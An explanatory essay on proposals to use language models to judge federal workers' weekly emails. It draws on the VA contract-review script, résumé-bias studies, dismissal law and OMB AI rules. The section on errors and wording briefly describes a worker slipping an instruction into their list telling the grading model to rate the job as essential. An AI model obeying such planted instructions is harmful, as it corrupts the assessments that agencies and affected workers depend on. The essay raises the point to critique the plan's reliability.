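The plan's defenders could start with Kupor's argument that federal managers inflate performance ratings, which older figures support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that managers had given about 99% of permanent staff below the senior executive level a rating of "fully successful" or better in 2013. Officials at one agency also could not read millions of replies by hand. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, pointed out that language models can.

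Both points are fair, but they don't help the plan much. A weekly list is a worker's account of their own work, written under threat of dismissal, so it is probably more flattering than a manager's rating. And only an office that collects everyone's replies needs a machine to read them. A manager with ten staff can read the week's 50 or so bullet points in a few minutes.

### What five bullet points leave out

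Take two invented employees of a veterans' hospital. The first is its radiation safety officer, who had a quiet week:

- Checked staff radiation badges, all normal
- Inspected the storage room, nothing to report
- Answered two questions from nurses
- Updated the logbook
- No incidents

The second coordinates programmes:

- Led a meeting of 14 stakeholders on patient experience
- Briefed senior leaders on progress towards strategic goals
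- Drafted a roadmap for improving services
- Resolved competing priorities across three departments
- Secured agreement on next quarter's milestones

Someone who knew nothing else about the hospital might well conclude that the coordinator matters more, although a safety officer's best weeks are those when nothing happens.

Suppose the radiation safety officers at two hospitals send the same five lines. At the first hospital, no one else is qualified for the role. Federal rules require hospitals that treat patients with radioactive materials to appoint a radiation safety officer, so if this one left, the hospital might have to suspend some cancer treatments. At the second, two colleagues are qualified to take over, and the hospital will stop offering those treatments next month. The first job is necessary and the second soon won't be, but neither a model nor a person could tell them apart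 from the lists alone.

OPM could have given a model more information, since its personnel database holds job titles, grades and locations. A good model would probably have treated the title "radiation safety officer" as a reason for caution. But the hospital, not OPM, knows who can cover for whom and what it plans to close. A model with access to staffing plans, licences and budgets might make a useful first pass at finding unnecessary jobs, but the weekly list would then add very little.

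It would also be hard to test such a model, because nobody has a set of federal jobs with agreed answers. OPM's use of "mission-critical" that month illustrates the problem. It told agencies to dismiss their probationary employees, most of them in their first year or two of service, by 17 February unless the agency had identified them as mission-critical. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes agencies' attempts to keep theirs. The National Transportation Safety Board told OPM that all 20 of its probationary employees were critical to public safety. It had to write again, explaining that 19 of them were working on two recent air crashes and a bridge collapse, before an OPM adviser wrote that it was "fine to exempt them". The Justice Department argued that 92% of its roughly 10,500 probationary employees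 did critical work.

Judge William Alsup found that OPM granted some exemptions with "no explanation at all". Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month. As far as anyone knows, people made these decisions. A developer who tested a model against them would learn whether it could predict what OPM's advisers would accept, but not whether it could tell which jobs the government needed. An agency could instead cut some jobs and see what went wrong, but the cuts could do harm, and some failures take years to appear.

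### Errors, wording and scale

Researchers have tested models on scoring résumés, a similar but easier task. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang asked language models to choose between résumés written by people and versions written by models. The models tended to prefer their own writing. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. Simple countermeasures cut this bias by more than half.

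In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names suggesting different genders and races. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores than other candidates with similar qualifications. At a given cut-off score, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

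An agency could reduce the second problem by removing names from the lists before a model reads them, although job titles and writing style can give similar hints. Checking for such differences may become less routine. In 2026 OPM removed from its regulations all references to federal guidelines on testing whether a selection method disadvantages particular groups, after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines unlawfully encouraged race-conscious decisions.

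The preference for AI-written text is harder to deal with, because workers would soon learn to exploit it. A safety officer could ask a chatbot to rewrite a ten-minute check, "inspected the storage room, nothing to report", as "ensured uninterrupted compliance with radiological safety requirements". Desk workers with access to a chatbot could do this more easily than firefighters or prison guards. A worker might also add a sentence telling the model to rate the job as essential. Newer models are better at ignoring such instructions, but they would still be judging text written by people with a strong reason to make their jobs sound important.

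Small error rates matter more when a system covers the whole government. If a model judged 2.3 million workers twice and gave a different verdict the second time for 2% of them, 46,000 people would be affected. Engineers can often make a model repeat its answers by adjusting its settings, but that would not show which of the two answers was right.

A high accuracy rate can also be misleading. Suppose that 5% of those 2.3 million jobs are unnecessary and that a model correctly judges 95% of the necessary jobs and 95% of the unnecessary ones. It would correctly flag 109,250 of the 115,000 unnecessary jobs. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 2,185,000 necessary jobs, which is another 109,250, so half of the jobs it flagged would be necessary.

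Unlike someone wrongly recorded as resigning, a worker whose job a model calls unnecessary can only disagree with it.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The best-documented comparison is DOGE's review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a script that used a model to identify which contracts were "munchable", his word for ones the department could cancel. The script instructed the model to flag anything that didn't directly support patient care.

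The AI and purchasing experts ProPublica consulted found many faults. The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model put the value of around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands of dollars. It flagged internet service for the department's offices because the service was several steps removed from patient care. It also flagged more than 500 contracts because the department's own staff could supposedly do the work, though it had no information on whether the department had the staff or whether this would cost more.

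In one case, the model failed to extract any details from a contract and marked every field "not found", but still labeled the contract munchable on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model had treated missing information as evidence that the work was unnecessary, and it could easily do the same with the weekly list of a safety officer who had nothing to report.

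Lavingia accepted that there were mistakes and blamed them on a shortage of time and an older model, which he had to use because the department already had a contract for it. He also pointed out that other people would check his list before anyone cancelled anything, and that the department's staff had corrected the wrong values. The department defended the review as "a commonsense precedent". Human checking works well for some of these errors, since an official can look up a contract's value in a public database, but no such database records whether a job is necessary.

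Better models would fix part of this. OpenAI's models at the time could already take in more than 50 times as much text as the script supplied, and a newer model would be less likely to invent a contract's value or mishandle conflicting instructions. But a better model told to flag everything outside direct patient care would follow that instruction more closely. Somebody would still have to decide whether hospitals need internet access, audits and equipment maintenance. ProPublica found that Lavingia's instructions corrected earlier errors only where the model had flagged too few contracts. That was a choice about which mistakes to tolerate, and a better model would not have changed it.

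### What the law requires before a dismissal

Most career federal employees who have finished probation have strong legal protection. To dismiss one for poor performance, an agency normally uses one of two chapters of the federal personnel code. Under chapter 43, it must have told the employee the job's standards and given them a chance to improve. Under chapter 75, which also covers misconduct, it must show that dismissal would promote "the efficiency of the service". Either way, the employee gets 30 days' written notice in most cases, a chance to reply, a written decision and usually an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. A model's opinion of five bullet points would be very weak evidence under either chapter.

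A verdict that a job isn't mission-critical would fit a layoff better, since it concerns the job rather than the person. In a layoff, the law requires agencies to consider each employee's type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance ratings, and generally to give 60 days' notice. These rules mostly govern who leaves once an agency has decided which jobs to abolish. Agencies have much more freedom in that earlier decision, and a model's verdicts could have had the most influence there, with the least chance of challenge.

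OPM weakened the protections for some staff in February 2026. Its final rule on "Schedule Policy/Career" created a category for career employees whose work influences policy. They will serve at will, outside chapters 43 and 75. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that an estimated 50,000 employees will lose the right to appeal disciplinary actions. About 94% of the public comments on the proposal opposed it. OPM argues that the usual procedures let people with real power over policy avoid accountability. Its *Schedule Policy/Career Implementation Guidance Memorandum* told agencies that no job would move into the category until the president issued an order. The rule leaves existing layoff procedures in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark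 Rule*.

The rule came too late to affect anyone who answered the weekly emails, but in future an agency could dismiss someone in this category without having to defend a model's assessment before the appeals board.

Unions are also challenging a newer rule on "suitability" for federal employment. According to the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the rule lets OPM declare another agency's employee unsuitable and order their dismissal. OPM did not have this power when the weekly emails went out. The rule concerns an employee's conduct rather than whether the job is needed, so it would not make a "not mission-critical" verdict grounds for dismissal.

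The unions' challenge to the weekly email itself did not succeed. AFGE and other groups had sued OPM on 19 February 2025 over the probationary dismissals, and added the email to the case the day after it arrived. JURIST's *US federal workers amend lawsuit challenging new federal reporting requirement* (2025) explains their argument that OPM had imposed a new rule on the whole workforce without the public notice and comment period that federal law requires. They noted that OPM had never before claimed to require every federal worker to report to it. But the emergency order they asked for, set out in AFGE's *Proposed Order Granting Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), dealt only with the dismissals.

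Alsup ruled in September 2025 that OPM had unlawfully directed those dismissals, because only the agencies had authority over their own staff. He ordered most of the agencies to write to the people they had dismissed and say that their performance was not the reason. He did not order reinstatement, because the Supreme Court had already paused an earlier order requiring it. His final judgment, attached to AFGE's *Appellees' Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Appeals as Moot* (2025), denied the unions further relief. He does not seem to have ruled on whether the weekly email was lawful. The government has appealed.

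### The high-impact AI rules

The White House budget office, OMB, issued rules on federal uses of AI in April 2025, about six weeks after the first weekly email. The rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used in performance management and termination is high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption, but it has to document its reasons.

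For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before deploying it, write an impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews, monitor the results and train the staff who use it. People affected by its decisions must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI. But small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can also waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

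These rules would have been a serious obstacle to the plan NBC's sources described, because an agency can hardly test a model's verdicts meaningfully without knowing which ones are correct. But OMB gave agencies a year to document that they were following the safeguards, and OPM had ended its role in the weekly lists eight months before that deadline.

One reply is that the model would only summarise or recommend, and a person would decide. OPM's August 2026 memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises agencies that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches their own conclusion. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The memo covers hiring rather than dismissal, but it interprets the same OMB definition.

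This test is demanding when applied to the weekly lists. An official who approved 1,000 verdicts in an eight-hour day would spend less than 30 seconds on each and would clearly fail it. Reading the original list as well would not help much, because the list doesn't contain the evidence either. The official would have to find out what the job involves and who else could do it, so the model would save very little work.

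OPM wrote the memo to encourage AI use. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, thought agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried about how agencies would apply them. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job, yet an agency may still decide that the tool needs none of the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). The same could happen with a model that summarised weekly lists, since a manager who read "routine checks, no incidents" might never read the list itself.

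### The fear of political screening

Some workers worried more that a model would look for disloyalty than that it would misjudge their jobs. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Trump appointees had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to monitor staff. The managers were told that the AI would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency told Reuters that it was considering AI to make its administration more efficient but was not using it in personnel decisions made with DOGE. That reply did not settle whether anyone was monitoring messages.

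The report is weaker evidence than it may seem. Reuters' sources described what appointees had told managers, and an appointee could have exaggerated to keep staff quiet. Reuters did not connect the monitoring to the weekly lists, and no evidence has emerged that anyone screened the lists for political views.

Still, the lists would have worked fairly well for screening. A model can't tell from five bullet points whether a hospital needs its safety officer, but it can easily recognise a reply that insults Musk. Switching from judging jobs to screening workers takes one new sentence of instructions and no new data, and workers would have no way of noticing. OPM had also reserved the option of using replies in personnel decisions.

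Most career staff cannot legally be fired for their political affiliation, and federal employees have some constitutional protection when they speak as citizens on public matters. People who cannot appeal have a harder time enforcing those protections. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* notes that OPM's reasons for removing people under Schedule Policy/Career include "subversion of presidential directives", which a hostile official could read broadly. The administration maintains that these remain career jobs and that agencies will fill them on a nonpartisan basis.

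A model has one advantage over a biased manager, who can keep their reasons private. Its instructions are written down, so an auditor who obtained them could see whether the model had been told to look for criticism of the president. Outsiders discovered what was wrong with the Veterans Affairs review by reading the model's instructions. This check only works if the agency keeps the instructions and lets somebody see them.
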